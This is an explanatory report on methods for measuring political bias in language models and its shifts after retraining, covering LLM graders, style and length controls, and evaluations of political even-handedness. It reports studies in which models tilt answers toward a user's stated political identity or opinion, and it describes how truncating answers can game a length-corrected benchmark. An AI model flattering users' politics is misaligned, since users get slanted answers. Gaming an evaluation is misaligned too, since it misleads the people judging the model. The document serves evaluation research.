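Pairwise choices avoid numerical scales. The grader sees the old and new answers to the same question, unlabelled and in random order, and picks the one further to the left. The win rate is the share of questions on which the new answer is further right, with ties counting as half. In the invented example, eight answers moved right and two did not move, so the win rate is 90%. A rate of 50% means the new answers are further right as often as the old ones.

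The Bradley-Terry model turns win rates into scores. It gives each version i a position θᵢ and assumes that

P(i beats j) = e^θᵢ / (e^θᵢ + e^θⱼ)

so the logarithm of the odds that i beats j is θᵢ − θⱼ. A win rate of 90% corresponds to a gap of ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.2. With only two versions, this adds nothing to the win rate. With more, it places them all on one line. If version B is further right than version A in 70% of comparisons, and version C is further right than B in 70%, the model predicts that C will be further right than A in about 84%. If the real figure is far from that, the versions probably don't differ along a single line.

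*Large Language Models Can Be a Viable Substitute for Expert Political Surveys* (2025) used this method to place US federal agencies, asking three LLMs which of two agencies people perceive as more liberal. It lists as one advantage that the result does not depend on an LLM's private scale for producing numbers. Licht and colleagues' *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) cites research in which human annotators' comparisons measured traits of texts more reliably than experts' direct ratings. According to *Allocate Marginal Reviews to Borderline Papers Using LLM Comparative Ranking* (2026), which ranks conference submissions, comparisons are also less affected when the grading model changes, as long as the model's preferences are reasonably consistent.

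A win rate, however, doesn't measure how far apart two answers are. If every answer moved right by a tenth of a point and the grader detected the shift each time, the win rate would be 100% and the Bradley-Terry gap would be infinite. Bradley-Terry scores also have no natural zero. They can show that a new version is further right than the old one, but not that it is closer to neutral, unless the comparisons include anchor responses (sample answers of known lean).

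### When opposite movements cancel

A mean shift of zero can hide large changes. The table shows two invented models, each tested on two topics.

| | Guns: before → after | Trade: before → after | Mean shift | Mean absolute change | Mean distance from zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | −5 → −1 (+4) | +3 → −1 (−4) | 0 | 4 | 4 → 1 |
| Model 2 | −1 → +3 (+4) | +1 → −3 (−4) | 0 | 4 | 1 → 3 |

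In each model, one topic moved 4 points right and the other 4 points left, so the signed mean is (4 − 4)/2 = 0. The mean absolute change, (1/n) Σ|dᵢ|, ignores the signs and is 4. A developer who published only the signed mean could truthfully say that neither model had shifted, while users who asked about guns would find the answers very different. Kaplan saw this in a preliminary run, where an overall score across seven kinds of behaviour did not move although two of the seven showed clear changes.

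The absolute change isn't enough on its own either. It doesn't show direction, and it is above zero even when nothing has changed, because positive and negative noise no longer cancel. If the score differences between two runs of an unchanged model have a standard deviation of 2 points, the mean absolute change will be about 1.6. The absolute change can therefore be interpreted only by comparing it with the result of a null test. Averaging the scores within each topic before taking absolute values removes much of the noise.

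The last column of the table shows whether the model moved towards neutral, which means moving left if it started right of zero. Model 1 moved towards neutral and Model 2 moved away from it, although their other two figures are identical. In the ten-question example, the signed shift was +1.5, but the mean distance from zero fell by only 1.1, from 2.7 to 1.6, because one answer left zero and another crossed it. For the second scorer, who placed every answer 2 points further right, the distance fell by 0.3, from 1.7 to 1.4.

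A model's score can also move toward zero while most of its answers stay on the same side. Debevc and colleagues told Google's Gemma 3 27B to answer the Political Compass Test as a centrist, which mostly changed how strongly it answered. The share of economic propositions on which its most likely answer was "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree" fell from 61% to 21%, while the share of its economic answers that pointed left fell only from 71% to 64%.

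### Which grading errors cancel

A simple error model shows what a difference can and can't remove. Let t be an answer's true position on the axis and y the grader's score for question i under condition c:

y_ic = a + b·t_ic + g_c + e_ic

The offset a is the same for every answer. The stretch b is above 1 if the grader exaggerates differences and below 1 if it compresses them. The term g_c is an error that depends on the condition, and e_ic is random noise. Subtracting the mean scores gives

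measured shift = b × (true shift) + (g_after − g_before) + noise

The offset a cancels, so the second scorer measured the same shift as the first. A grader with a stretch of 1.5 measures a true shift of +1 as +1.5, which is too large but has the right sign. If that grader also places the new version's answers 2 points too far left, it measures −0.5, and a real move to the right looks like a move to the left.

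Random noise shrinks as the developer adds questions, but the condition-dependent error does not, so a test with thousands of questions can produce a narrow confidence interval around a false shift. The condition-dependent error can arise when the grader can tell which version wrote an answer, or when the new answers differ in length or tone. Kaplan found that random error in the AI scorer accounted for only 2–16% of the variability in a comparison, and concluded that more questions would help more than a better scorer. That advice is sound for noise but doesn't address a bias that appears only after the change. Kaplan also argues that a grader's biases cancel if they are the same before and after the change, unless the change falls entirely within a blind spot, where b is effectively zero.

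A less obvious problem arises when a grader stretches one side of the scale more than the other. Suppose a grader is accurate on the left half but multiplies distances on the right half by 1.5. A neutral model that moves 3 points towards conservative users and 3 points towards progressive ones will then score +4.5 and −3, so it will seem to yield more to conservatives. The ends of the scale shrink shifts instead, because an answer that already scores −8 can move only 2 points further left.

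Developers can check for these errors before they trust a shift. They can shuffle the old and new answers into a single batch, remove any sign of their origin and have one grader score them all. They can also include pairs of answers that differ in a known way. Kaplan did something similar by fine-tuning models on known shares of harmful advice to find out how the measured change varied with the share. A political version could use known shares of partisan answers.

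### Why shifts are less reliable than levels

Even a grader with no bias at all will measure individual shifts less reliably than levels. Suppose the scores before and after have the same variance V and the same reliability r, where r is the share of the variance that is real and not noise. Let c be the correlation between the two sets of scores. The variance of the differences is 2V(1 − c). Noise contributes V(1 − r) to each score and so 2V(1 − r) to their difference, as long as the errors in the two scores are independent. The rest, 2V(r − c), is real, so the reliability of the differences is

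r_diff = (r − c) / (1 − c)

If each set of scores has a reliability of 0.9 and the correlation between them is 0.8, the reliability of the shifts is 0.1/0.2 = 0.5. Half of the variation in the measured shifts is then noise, compared with a tenth of the variation in the scores themselves. Subtraction removes the variation that the two sets share, which is mostly real, and keeps the noise from both. If the correlation were 0.6, the reliability of the shifts would be 0.75.

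This limits claims about which topics or models moved most, but the mean shift can still be precise. If retraining moved every answer by exactly 1 point, the shifts would have no real variation and their reliability would be zero, but the mean could be very accurate. A high correlation between the two sets of scores even helps when estimating the mean, because it makes the paired standard error small.

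### Thirteen models and three graders

*How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) is a good test of these ideas because the researchers measured many shifts and had three LLM graders score the same answers. They wrote a short news item for each of 450 political dilemmas across five policy areas, with evidence for both sides. In one, a city raises its minimum wage, low-wage workers' hourly earnings rise by 20%, and 12% of small businesses report moving operations to neighbouring areas.

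Thirteen models commented on these items under four conditions. The baseline prompt contained only the news item and general instructions. The second prompt added a description of the user as one of nine American political types, such as "Faith and Flag Conservatives". The third added a first-person opinion from the user without the description, and the fourth added both. GPT-OSS-120B, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.6 27B scored each answer from −10 (left) to +10 (right). The researchers averaged the scores and subtracted the baseline score.

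An identity label alone moved all 13 models towards the politics it implied. The largest shifts, in Kimi K2.5 and GLM-4.7, reached 9 points to the right and 7 to the left. The effect of a stated opinion varied widely between models. Llama 3.3 70B's answers to right-wing and left-wing opinions were 10.3 points apart, Qwen3 32B's were only 1.1 apart, and Kimi K2.5 moved away from the user's opinion, with a gap of −5.2. Models that responded more to identity tended to respond less to opinion, with a rank correlation of −0.76 across the 13.

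The graders agreed closely on baseline scores but much less on shifts. Rank correlations between pairs of graders were at least 0.91 for the baseline and at least 0.62 for the shift caused by identity alone. The correlations ranged from 0.38 to 0.76 for the shift caused by identity plus opinion. Averaging the three graders' scores recovers some of the lost reliability. If the three correlations averaged 0.57, the middle of that range, the mean score would have a reliability of about 0.80, but only if the graders did not share errors.

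Fu and colleagues assume that any systematic grader bias is roughly stable across conditions, so that it cancels out. Part of their design supports this. The graders saw the dilemma, the news item and the model's answer, but not the user's identity or opinion, so they could not react to the condition directly. If each grader's scores were distorted only by a fixed offset and a fixed scale factor, all three would rank the shifts in the same order, apart from noise. A correlation of 0.38 is far below that level of agreement. Noise could account for some of the gap, since graders with perfectly stable biases would still agree less about shifts than about levels.

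The comparison between the two kinds of shift casts more doubt on the assumption. Both subtract the same baseline, and adding an opinion did not generally make the shifts smaller, yet the graders agreed less when an opinion was added. One harmless explanation is that stated opinions pushed the answers towards similar positions and left less real variation for the graders to agree about. Opinionated prompts may also have produced a kind of answer that the graders handled differently. For example, when a conservative user complained about air-quality rules, Llama 3.3 70B sympathised with small businesses and families, then suggested a more balanced approach that also considered the environment. The graders gave this answer an average of +8.5, in a band meant for answers that explicitly put right-leaning values first. Many readers would surely place it lower. If a sympathetic tone raises the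 score, and users who state an opinion receive more sympathy, then the error depends on the condition. The researchers compared the graders with human raters only in the identity-plus-opinion condition, so their comparison can't show whether the graders' error changes from one condition to another.

The assumption is therefore unproven, and doubtful where the user states both an identity and an opinion. A modest grading error is too small to explain swings of 7 to 9 points. The exact sizes and the ranking of models in the combined condition are less certain, and Fu and colleagues advise caution about both.

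The error model also raises a question about the researchers' conclusion that identity and opinion signals combine less than additively. The combined shift averaged 3.8 to 7.1 points, depending on the model, while the separate effects add up to 6.6 to 10.5 points. But an answer that already scores +8.5 can gain only 1.5 more points, so the scale's upper limit may account for some of the shortfall. The researchers acknowledge that the scale may also be asymmetric, which would affect any comparison between rightward and leftward swings.

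### How prompts and users move the baseline

A shift is measured from a baseline score, which depends on how the researcher asks the questions. Faulborn and colleagues put each statement to the models in 30 ways, using ten introductory phrases and three versions of the statement. One untuned Llama 2 model scored moderately left when asked for its opinion and strongly right when told "Please respond to the provided statement." Scores for models trained to follow instructions varied less, with GPT-3.5 the main exception. Debevc and colleagues found that changing the language of the Political Compass Test often moved a model's coordinates by 0.5 to 0.8 points on a scale from −10 to +10. The order of the options can matter far more. A model that always picked the first option in the standard order would score +4.36 on the social axis, well into the authoritarian half, regardless of what the propositions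 said.

Setting a model to always give its most likely answer doesn't solve this. Debevc and colleagues found that the setting removed the visible randomness but made the results more sensitive to small changes in the prompt. In the larger models, the total uncertainty stayed about the same. With this setting, repeated runs of one prompt will look very stable, but they are poor evidence of how the model would respond to a slightly different prompt.

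The default prompt may also imply a particular user. Törnberg and Schimmel asked six models which answer the person asking wanted to hear. The models chose the option favoured by Democrats 75% of the time when they had no information about that person, compared with 87% for a self-declared progressive Democrat and 19% for a conservative Republican. When asked to describe the likely asker, they named a researcher, pollster or academic in 94% of replies. Telling the models that the asker was an academic auditor barely changed their political answers, which is consistent with their already answering as if someone similar were asking. Törnberg and Schimmel note that a model's description of the asker may not reflect what drives its answers. Still, a retrained model could appear to move right on a standard test only because it no longer answers as if an academic were asking, while its answers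 to users who state their politics stay the same.

Törnberg and Schimmel also found that the models furthest left at baseline moved furthest right for a conservative asker, with a correlation of 0.80. They interpreted this as the models accommodating the user. That interpretation needs caution because the shift is measured from the same baseline. If noise makes a model look too left-wing at baseline, it also makes the later move to the right look too large, and this alone produces a positive correlation. With six models, it is hard to judge how much of the 0.80 is real. Measuring the baseline lean on one half of the questions and the shift on the other half would prevent the same question-level noise from affecting both figures.

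The size of a shift may depend less on a model's starting point than the score itself does. Fu and colleagues repeated their experiment with five models told to play a left-wing, centrist or right-wing character. The assigned character explained between 11% and 25% of the variance in the models' scores, but no more than 1.3% of the variance in how far a user could move them.

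## Measuring change in style, and separating it from change in politics

Subtracting the score before retraining from the score after measures a shift in style just as it does a shift in politics. If a model's answers averaged 300 words before retraining and 420 after, the shift on a terse-to-wordy axis is +120 words. Retraining often changes politics and style together, and a scorer can mistake one for the other.

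A stylistic axis is a way two answers can differ while making the same claims. Researchers have not agreed on a list of these axes. *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?* (2026), for example, uses tone, structure, perspective and figurative language. The six axes below are the most likely to matter when the answers may also differ politically.

| Axis | Runs from → to | What a program can count | What the count misses |
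|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Terse → wordy | Words | Whether the extra words add anything |
| Formatting | Plain prose → heavy layout | Headings, bold text, list items | Whether the layout suits the question |
| Hedging | Blunt → tentative | "Perhaps", "may", "some argue" | Doubt expressed in other words |
| Warmth | Cold → friendly | Emoji, thanks, exclamation marks | Sarcasm, or sympathy without stock phrases |
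| Formality | Casual → formal | Slang, contractions | Stiffness in plain words |
| Emotional language | Flat → emotive | Words from a list of emotive terms | A harrowing fact told calmly |

### Counting features and grading traits

Counting is exact, but a count may not measure the trait the researcher cares about. A program that counts "may" as a hedge will include the month of May and miss "it's hard to say".

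A count can also depend on another feature, such as length. The type-token ratio, a common measure of vocabulary, divides the number of different words in a text by the total number of words. It falls as a text gets longer, because common words repeat, so a model that starts writing longer answers will appear to have a poorer vocabulary. The moving-average version avoids most of this by computing the ratio within a sliding window of, say, 50 words. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, used both measures to analyze votes from Compar:IA, a French government website where users compare answers from two anonymous models. An answer whose moving-average ratio was one standard deviation higher had 16.8% better odds of winning, while the same increase in the plain ratio was associated with 26.3% worse odds. The researchers advise against interpreting the plain ratio as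 a measure of variety.

The alternative is to ask a grader how strongly an answer expresses a trait. Arena's *Sentiment Control* combines the two methods. Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is another site where people vote between two anonymous answers. A program counted the emoji in each answer, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash sorted the answers by tone into five categories, from "very negative" to "very positive". Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and very negative answers beat them 54% of the time. Arena attributes the second result to users who ask a chatbot to insult them for fun.

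Those labels are less trustworthy than the emoji counts. Arena's post doesn't report checking them against human ratings. The grader also read the whole conversation, though it was told to ignore the user's messages. If it didn't fully ignore them, an angry user could have made a calm answer seem colder. Hiding the user's messages would remove that risk, but a grader sometimes needs to see the request to recognise a joke.

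Trait scores are also common in research on steering, which alters a model's internal activity as it writes to strengthen a concept or style. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini score each answer 0, 1 or 2 for no, partial or clear expression of the intended concept. They then measured side effects on fluency, relevance, knowledge, safety and other properties. For each property, they subtracted the steered model's score from the unsteered model's score on the same prompts, so a positive number meant damage.

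On the larger of the two models tested, one method raised expression of the intended concept by 1.30 points out of 2, but worsened results on eleven rescaled measures by an average of 0.12. No steering method produced stronger expression than a well-written prompt without also doing more damage. The side effects tended to grow when the prompts were in other languages, even where the concept was expressed just as clearly. Someone who makes a model warmer should therefore test what else has changed, including its politics.

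Yang and colleagues dropped the sign from their social-bias scores. This doesn't suit measuring political bias, because an unsigned score can hide a reversal in the direction of bias, as OpenAI's 0 to 1 score can.

### How style contaminates other scores

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested whether graders favour a style when the content is the same. Five LLM graders compared pairs of answers, one in plain prose and the other in markdown, the code for headings, bold text and lists. A fair grader should have called every pair a tie. The bias score was the share of pairs in which the grader chose markdown minus the share in which it chose prose. It was +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, +0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, +0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B and +0.10 for GPT-4o.

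To check whether markdown really is easier to read, Soumik gave 30 of the pairs to two people, who preferred the markdown version 57% of the time on average. Four of the graders preferred it in 73–97% of the same pairs. The human figure is rough because it comes from two annotators and 30 pairs. Noise could explain part of the smallest gap between graders and people, 16 points, but can't easily explain the largest, 40 points.

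The graders disagreed about which length was better. When one answer was a padded version of the other, almost three times as long, Llama 3.3 70B leaned towards the long version (+0.44) and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly towards the short one (−0.12). Switching between these two graders could therefore reverse the apparent effect of padding. All five graders nearly always preferred a complete answer to one cut off in the middle, so they weren't judging by length alone. These are older models, and newer graders may behave differently.

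These are preferences for one answer over another, so they don't prove that formatting moves a score left or right. If formatting does move scores, retraining that adds headings will introduce an error that differs between conditions.

### Holding length fixed

In the invented example below, retraining has made most of a model's answers longer. A grader compares the old and new answers to each of 1,000 questions and chooses the better one.

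| The new answer is | Questions | New answer preferred | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer | 700 | 490 | 70% |
| About the same length | 200 | 104 | 52% |
| Shorter | 100 | 34 | 34% |
| All questions | 1,000 | 628 | 63% |

The developer could announce that the grader prefers the new model 63% of the time. Where the two answers are about equally long, though, the figure is 52%. That row uses only a fifth of the data. A logistic regression uses all of it:

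P(new preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ + φd)))

Here d is +1 if the new answer is longer, 0 if the lengths match and −1 if the new answer is shorter. The parameter θ measures the preference for the new model apart from length, and φ measures the effect of length. The best fit has θ ≈ 0.09 and φ ≈ 0.76. Setting d to zero gives the new model a win rate of 52%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 48% to 56%, so its lead is too small to distinguish from a tie.

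Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, applied this idea to a popular test in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. Their regression for model m against baseline b is

P(m preferred) = logistic[ (θₘ − θ_b) + φ·tanh(Δlength / SD) + (ψₘ − ψ_b)γₓ ]

where logistic(z) is 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The tanh function levels off, so an extra 500 words matters less if the answer is already much longer than the baseline's. The last term allows for the difficulty of each instruction x. After fitting the regression, they set the length term to zero and average the predicted probabilities. The result estimates how often the grader would have preferred the model if its answers had been as long as the baseline's.

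Before this correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own ordinary answers was 22.9% when it was told to be concise and 64.3% when it was told to be detailed. The correction narrowed this range to 41.9–51.6%. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) found that length instructions could still make another model's corrected win rate vary between 23% and 29%.

The correction also created a way to cheat. A developer could cut most of a model's answers down to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression would then attribute the losses to the answers' short length and discount them. In a test of this trick, the correction raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. A penalty on large values of φ reduced it to 12.2%, still more than three times the uncorrected figure.

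LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) extended the method to human votes on Chatbot Arena. The site already ranked models with a Bradley-Terry regression, and LMSYS, the group that ran it, added four style terms:

P(A beats B) = logistic[ βₐ − β_b + Σ γₖzₖ ]

Each z is the difference between the two answers on one feature, divided by their sum and then put on a common scale. Dividing by the sum makes the difference proportional, so answers of 500 and 520 tokens (words or pieces of words) differ by 2% of their sum, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 33%. The coefficient for length was 0.249, eight times the next largest, 0.031 for lists. With style held fixed, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th and Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

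Dubois and colleagues supported the AlpacaEval correction partly by showing that it raised the correlation with Chatbot Arena's ranking from 0.94 to 0.98. Four months later, LMSYS found that length also influenced Arena's votes, which weakens this argument. The closer match is evidence that the corrected grader resembles Arena's voters, but it can't show that the grader has stopped rewarding length.

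### What rankings control for now

Style control has since become common. Compar:IA applies it by default. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a ranking that adjusts for length, markdown and how long each answer took to load. *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's public release of its ranking code, includes a style-controlled example. Length control is also still used in tests with LLM graders, as in *Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

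The choice of terms varies with the setting. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the company dropped style terms from its ranking of search models in August 2025 because style affected votes differently in that setting. In May 2026 it added terms for two other biases it had found in votes cast partway through conversations. Voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies.

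In some newer rankings, some formatting features are more strongly associated with winning than length is. *RSI Arena* (2026), which compared ten models using 795 human votes, found larger coefficients for list items (0.29) and bold text (0.22) than for length (0.17). Controlling for style shrank the gap between the best and worst models from 365 rating points to 208. On Compar:IA, bold text also had a stronger association with winning than length did. These studies had different voters, models and sets of features, so they don't show that people's tastes have changed since 2024.

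A regression also can't cleanly separate features that occur together. On the same 127,092 Compar:IA votes, one standard deviation more bold text was associated with 20.4% higher odds of winning when the regression included only formatting, and 11.0% when it also included length and language. The association was strongest for politics and government, at 63.7%, compared with 22.3% for all topics under the same specification. The estimates for single topics are exploratory, but they are a reason to be careful when interpreting people's preferences between political answers.

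On Compar:IA's live site in July 2026, the adjustment lifted GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st and dropped Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th. Zilinskas and colleagues found no evidence that the adjusted rankings measure ability better. In their own data, controlling for formatting slightly lowered the correlation with all seven ability benchmarks they could use, though none of the drops was statistically clear. Formatting may sway voters regardless of content, and better models may also format better, but it's impossible to tell from votes alone how much of each is true. The researchers recommend publishing the raw and adjusted rankings side by side.

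### When the wording changes and the position does not

The same ambiguity affects political scores. Suppose a model's answer changes from "The minimum wage should rise" to "On balance, there may be a reasonable case for raising the minimum wage". Both answers support a rise. A scorer might place the first at −6 and the second at −2, a shift of 4 points to the right, while a scorer who labels answers only as for or against would find no shift. The numerical scores are reasonable because tentative support is weaker support, but "the model now hedges" describes the change better than "the model moved right".

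Warmth may have a similar effect, as in the sympathetic answer about air-quality rules that Fu and colleagues' graders placed at +8.5.

A single word can change a sentence's slant without changing its claim. "Congress voted to keep the estate tax" and "Congress voted to keep the death tax" report the same vote, but the tax's opponents prefer the term "death tax". A stance score wouldn't capture this difference, even though many readers would notice it.

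In *Measuring Political Bias in Large Language Models*, Bang, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured the content of a model's text separately from the polarity of its wording. They tested 11 open models on issues such as reproductive rights and climate change. Measuring the two separately lets a developer notice when a model has kept its positions but started describing one side in harsher terms.

A more direct method is to rewrite the answers. Suppose retraining moved a model's mean score from −2.5 to −1.0, and the new answers are also more hedged. An editor rewrites the old answers in the new style and the new answers in the old style, keeping the claims unchanged. One grader then scores all four sets, with these invented results:

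| | Old style | New style |
|---|---|---|
| Old claims | −2.5 | −1.5 |
| New claims | −2.0 | −1.0 |

Changing the style adds 1.0 point whichever claims the answers make, and changing the claims adds 0.5 points in either style, so two thirds of the 1.5-point shift comes from style. If the effect of style had differed between the two rows, there would be no single way to divide the shift. The method depends on careful rewriting, because an editor who removes a hedge can easily remove a real qualification with it. Its advantage over regression is that the researcher sets the style instead of inferring its effect from whichever answers happen to be long or hedged. LMSYS and Zilinskas et al. both regard such experiments as the way to resolve their own uncertainty.

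The developer can't tell from the table whether the point due to style is a grading error. To find out, the developer could ask people from both political sides to read the same four sets. If they also see less left-wing slant in the hedged versions, the new style has changed how the answers come across. If they see no difference, the grader is probably reacting to the hedging itself.

### When the style is the bias

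Controlling for style can remove what a researcher set out to measure. Imagine a model that writes 900 words when asked to argue for a higher minimum wage and 300 when asked to argue against it, with similar gaps on other issues. A grader finds the left-wing essay better in 80% of pairs. A length correction lowers the figure to 50%, and the model appears even-handed. The correction estimates how the essays would compare if they were equally long, but the conservative user still received a third as many words.

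Vocabulary raises the same problem. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) uses four methods, one of which compares a model's language with that of Republican and Democratic legislators. Wording is the evidence in that comparison, so controlling for it would leave nothing to measure. Controlling for wording would also remove the evidence of bias when a model uses loaded words about only one side in a war.

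Dubois and colleagues call length a "mediator", meaning a step through which the choice of model affects the grader's preference. Holding a mediator fixed isolates the effect that doesn't pass through it. This helps show whether a model's arguments have changed, but not whether its users now receive equal treatment, because they receive the style along with the arguments.

One way to decide is to measure the change in style separately for requests from each side:

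D = (change on right-wing requests) − (change on left-wing requests)

If retraining adds 120 words to answers to both left-wing and right-wing requests, D is zero, and it is reasonable to control for length when comparing the answers' politics. If it adds 200 words on left-wing requests and 40 on right-wing ones, the average change is still +120, but D is 40 − 200 = −160. The developer should then report the difference as a finding about bias instead of controlling for it. The same subtraction works for warmth, hedging or any other trait, provided that the scorer treats both sides' answers alike.

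A change in style can favor one political side even when D is zero. For example, removing emotive words from every answer applies the same edit to both sides, but it may weaken the side whose case depends more on personal stories. So a developer should still publish the unadjusted shift next to the adjusted one, and name the features the adjustment held fixed.

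## How LLM graders score political lean

In large tests, an LLM grader usually scores the political lean of a model's answers. The developer writes a rubric, shows the grader one answer or two side by side, and records either the verdict it writes or the probability it gives each possible verdict. The developer then combines these results into an average or a percentage. Any of these choices can change the size of the measured shift, and some discard its direction.

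### From two essays to one percentage

Anthropic published the grader's instructions along with the results of its November 2025 evaluation. The evaluation's 1,350 pairs of requests combine 150 topics in American politics with nine kinds of task, such as arguing for a position, writing a persuasive essay or telling a funny story. One pair might ask for an essay in favour of a higher minimum wage and an essay against it. The model under test answers each request separately. The grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then reads the two essays together and compares them on evidence and persuasiveness. It compares stories on creativity, execution and engagement, and explanations on comprehensiveness, clarity and accuracy.

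In the test described in Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, the grader chooses among three options: response A is better (A), response B is better (B), or the two are similarly helpful (C). A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so Anthropic can read the probability of "C" without waiting for the grader to write a letter. If the grader gives 0.15 to A, 0.25 to B and 0.60 to C, the pair counts as even-handed, because 0.60 is above the threshold of 0.5. A model's score is the percentage of pairs that pass.

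Anthropic also scores single answers for refusal and for how much they acknowledge opposing perspectives. The scale for opposing perspectives runs from 1, a direct and confident argument, to 5, an answer so hedged that its position is hard to identify. Anthropic adds the probabilities of scores 4 and 5, averages the result over the two answers in a pair, and applies the same threshold.

| Model | Even-handed | Acknowledges opposing perspectives | Refuses |
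|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | under 31% | under 9% |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | near zero |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% | 3% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | under 31% | under 9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% | 9% |

Anthropic regards the top four models as about equally even-handed, but the test set-ups differed. The Claude models, Grok and Llama ran with their system prompts, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without one. Claude's prompt included instructions on political even-handedness, and Anthropic acknowledges that such prompts can make a noticeable difference. A developer who tests a retrained model with a rewritten system prompt will therefore measure the combined effect of both changes.

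The score also doesn't reflect changes in probability that stay on one side of the threshold. A pair passes whether the grader gives C a probability of 0.51 or 0.99. If retraining lowered the probability of C from 0.95 to 0.55 on every pair, the model would still score 100%, but a further drop to 0.45 on every pair would reduce its score to zero.

### The direction that the percentage discards

A score of 90% shows that one side got a better answer in a tenth of the pairs, but not which side. The grader's probabilities contain that information. Let A be the answer to the right-wing request and B the answer to the left-wing one. For each pair, the direction is

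d = P(A) − P(B)

and its mean over all pairs is positive if right-wing requests tend to get the better answers.

Suppose a model passes 90 pairs out of 100, with A and B equally probable in each of those. In the ten failures, the grader gives probabilities of 0.1 to A, 0.7 to B and 0.2 to C. The mean of d over all 100 pairs is 10 × (0.1 − 0.7) / 100 = −0.06. After retraining, the same ten pairs fail with the probabilities of A and B reversed, so the mean is +0.06. The published score would be 90% both times, although the model now favours the other side. A pair can also pass with a lopsided result. For example, probabilities of 0.05 for A, 0.40 for B and 0.55 for C count as a pass, with a d of −0.35. If the grader gave these probabilities for every pair, the model would still score 100% for even-handedness.

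The calculation needs only a record of which letter stood for which side, with no extra grading. But if the right-wing answer always comes first, a grader that tends to pick the first answer will make the model look right-leaning. Grading each pair in both orders and averaging the results removes this bias if it is constant.

The two requests may also differ in difficulty. An honest writer can make a better case that human activity is warming the climate than that it isn't, so d may be negative on that topic even for a model that tries equally hard for both sides. This makes a single value of d hard to interpret. A change in d is easier to interpret, because the requests stay the same and most of the difference in difficulty cancels.

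Anthropic has continued to report on political bias in its system cards, which give test results for new models. The card for Claude Opus 4.5 reported the same three measures, according to *AI's Political Architecture*. According to the card for Claude Opus 4.8, that model is substantially more likely than Opus 4.7 to acknowledge opposing perspectives in political discussions. A card that Anthropic published in June 2026 has a section on political bias and even-handedness. Acknowledging opposing perspectives more often is a change in behaviour, but it doesn't favour the left or the right unless the model adds caveats to one side's arguments more often than to the other's. Anthropic could check this by subtracting the rate of caveats for left-wing requests from the rate for right-wing ones.

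### Why Claude and GPT-5 disagreed about Llama 4

As a check, Anthropic had GPT-5 grade a sample of 250 pairs for each model. GPT-5's even-handedness scores differed most from Claude's for Llama 4, so Anthropic's staff read the disputed pairs. GPT-5 had sometimes passed two kinds of pairs that Claude failed. In some, one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user asked, for instance by saying only that the issue is complex and people disagree. In others, both answers were helpful, but one had deeper arguments, more evidence or a clearer structure.

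Claude's verdicts seem closer to the rubric, which covers evidence and persuasiveness. But Anthropic wrote the rubric and decided what had gone wrong in the disputed pairs, so an outside review would be more convincing.

Some of the gap may come from the scoring method. Anthropic did not have GPT-5's token probabilities, so it used the letter GPT-5 wrote. If two graders both give 0.30 to A, 0.25 to B and 0.45 to C, the one that writes its most probable letter passes the pair, but the one that needs a probability above 0.5 for C fails it. Anthropic considered the 0.5 threshold close enough for even-handedness. For opposing perspectives, it lowered Claude's threshold to 0.1 to match GPT-5's verdicts, so percentages on that measure mean little unless the reader knows the threshold.

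### Can a company grade its own model?

In *AI's Political Architecture*, Andrew Hall calls the evaluations by OpenAI and Anthropic serious and thoughtful, and accepts that automated grading makes them easy to scale and repeat. But he objects that the companies use their own models to decide what counts as biased. He argues that a model can't be trusted to detect bias that comes from its own training data, its reinforcement learning and the policies added afterwards, just as partisans rarely think of themselves as biased. He adds that LLM grades often differ from how Americans perceive the same answers. Even if they matched, he thinks the public would be unlikely to trust them, because the models would be grading themselves.

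The argument about detection is the most damaging to the measurement. If a model's training gave it a weak grasp of the best conservative argument against rent control, it would leave that argument out of its essay and then, as a grader, fail to notice the omission. This could happen even if the model didn't favour its company's products.

In response, Anthropic repeated the analysis with Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 as graders and concluded that the findings did not depend strongly on the choice of grader, despite the disagreement over Llama 4. The Opus 4.1 results add little reassurance because Anthropic also makes that model, but GPT-5 comes from a competitor. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also gave Gemini and Grok slightly higher scores than it gave itself, which would be unlikely if it were biased towards its own developer.

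These checks are reasonable evidence against favouritism, but much weaker evidence against a blind spot that Claude and GPT-5 share. Anthropic released its prompts and rubrics, which partly answers the complaint about trust because outsiders can repeat the test with their own graders. If they use the same rubric, however, they are still using Anthropic's definition of even-handedness.

### Where graders put the centre

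Giving several graders an answer that is meant to be neutral can reveal an error they share. *PoliticsBench*, the multi-turn role-play test, gave Grok-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude-3.7-Sonnet three control answers to grade, one clearly left-leaning, one balanced and one clearly right-leaning. The study counts left as positive, so this report reverses its signs.

| Control answer | Mean score, from −100 (left) to +100 (right) | Standard deviation |
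|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | −50.1 | 7.8 |
| Balanced | −15.5 | 1.6 |
| Right-leaning | +62.3 | 10.6 |

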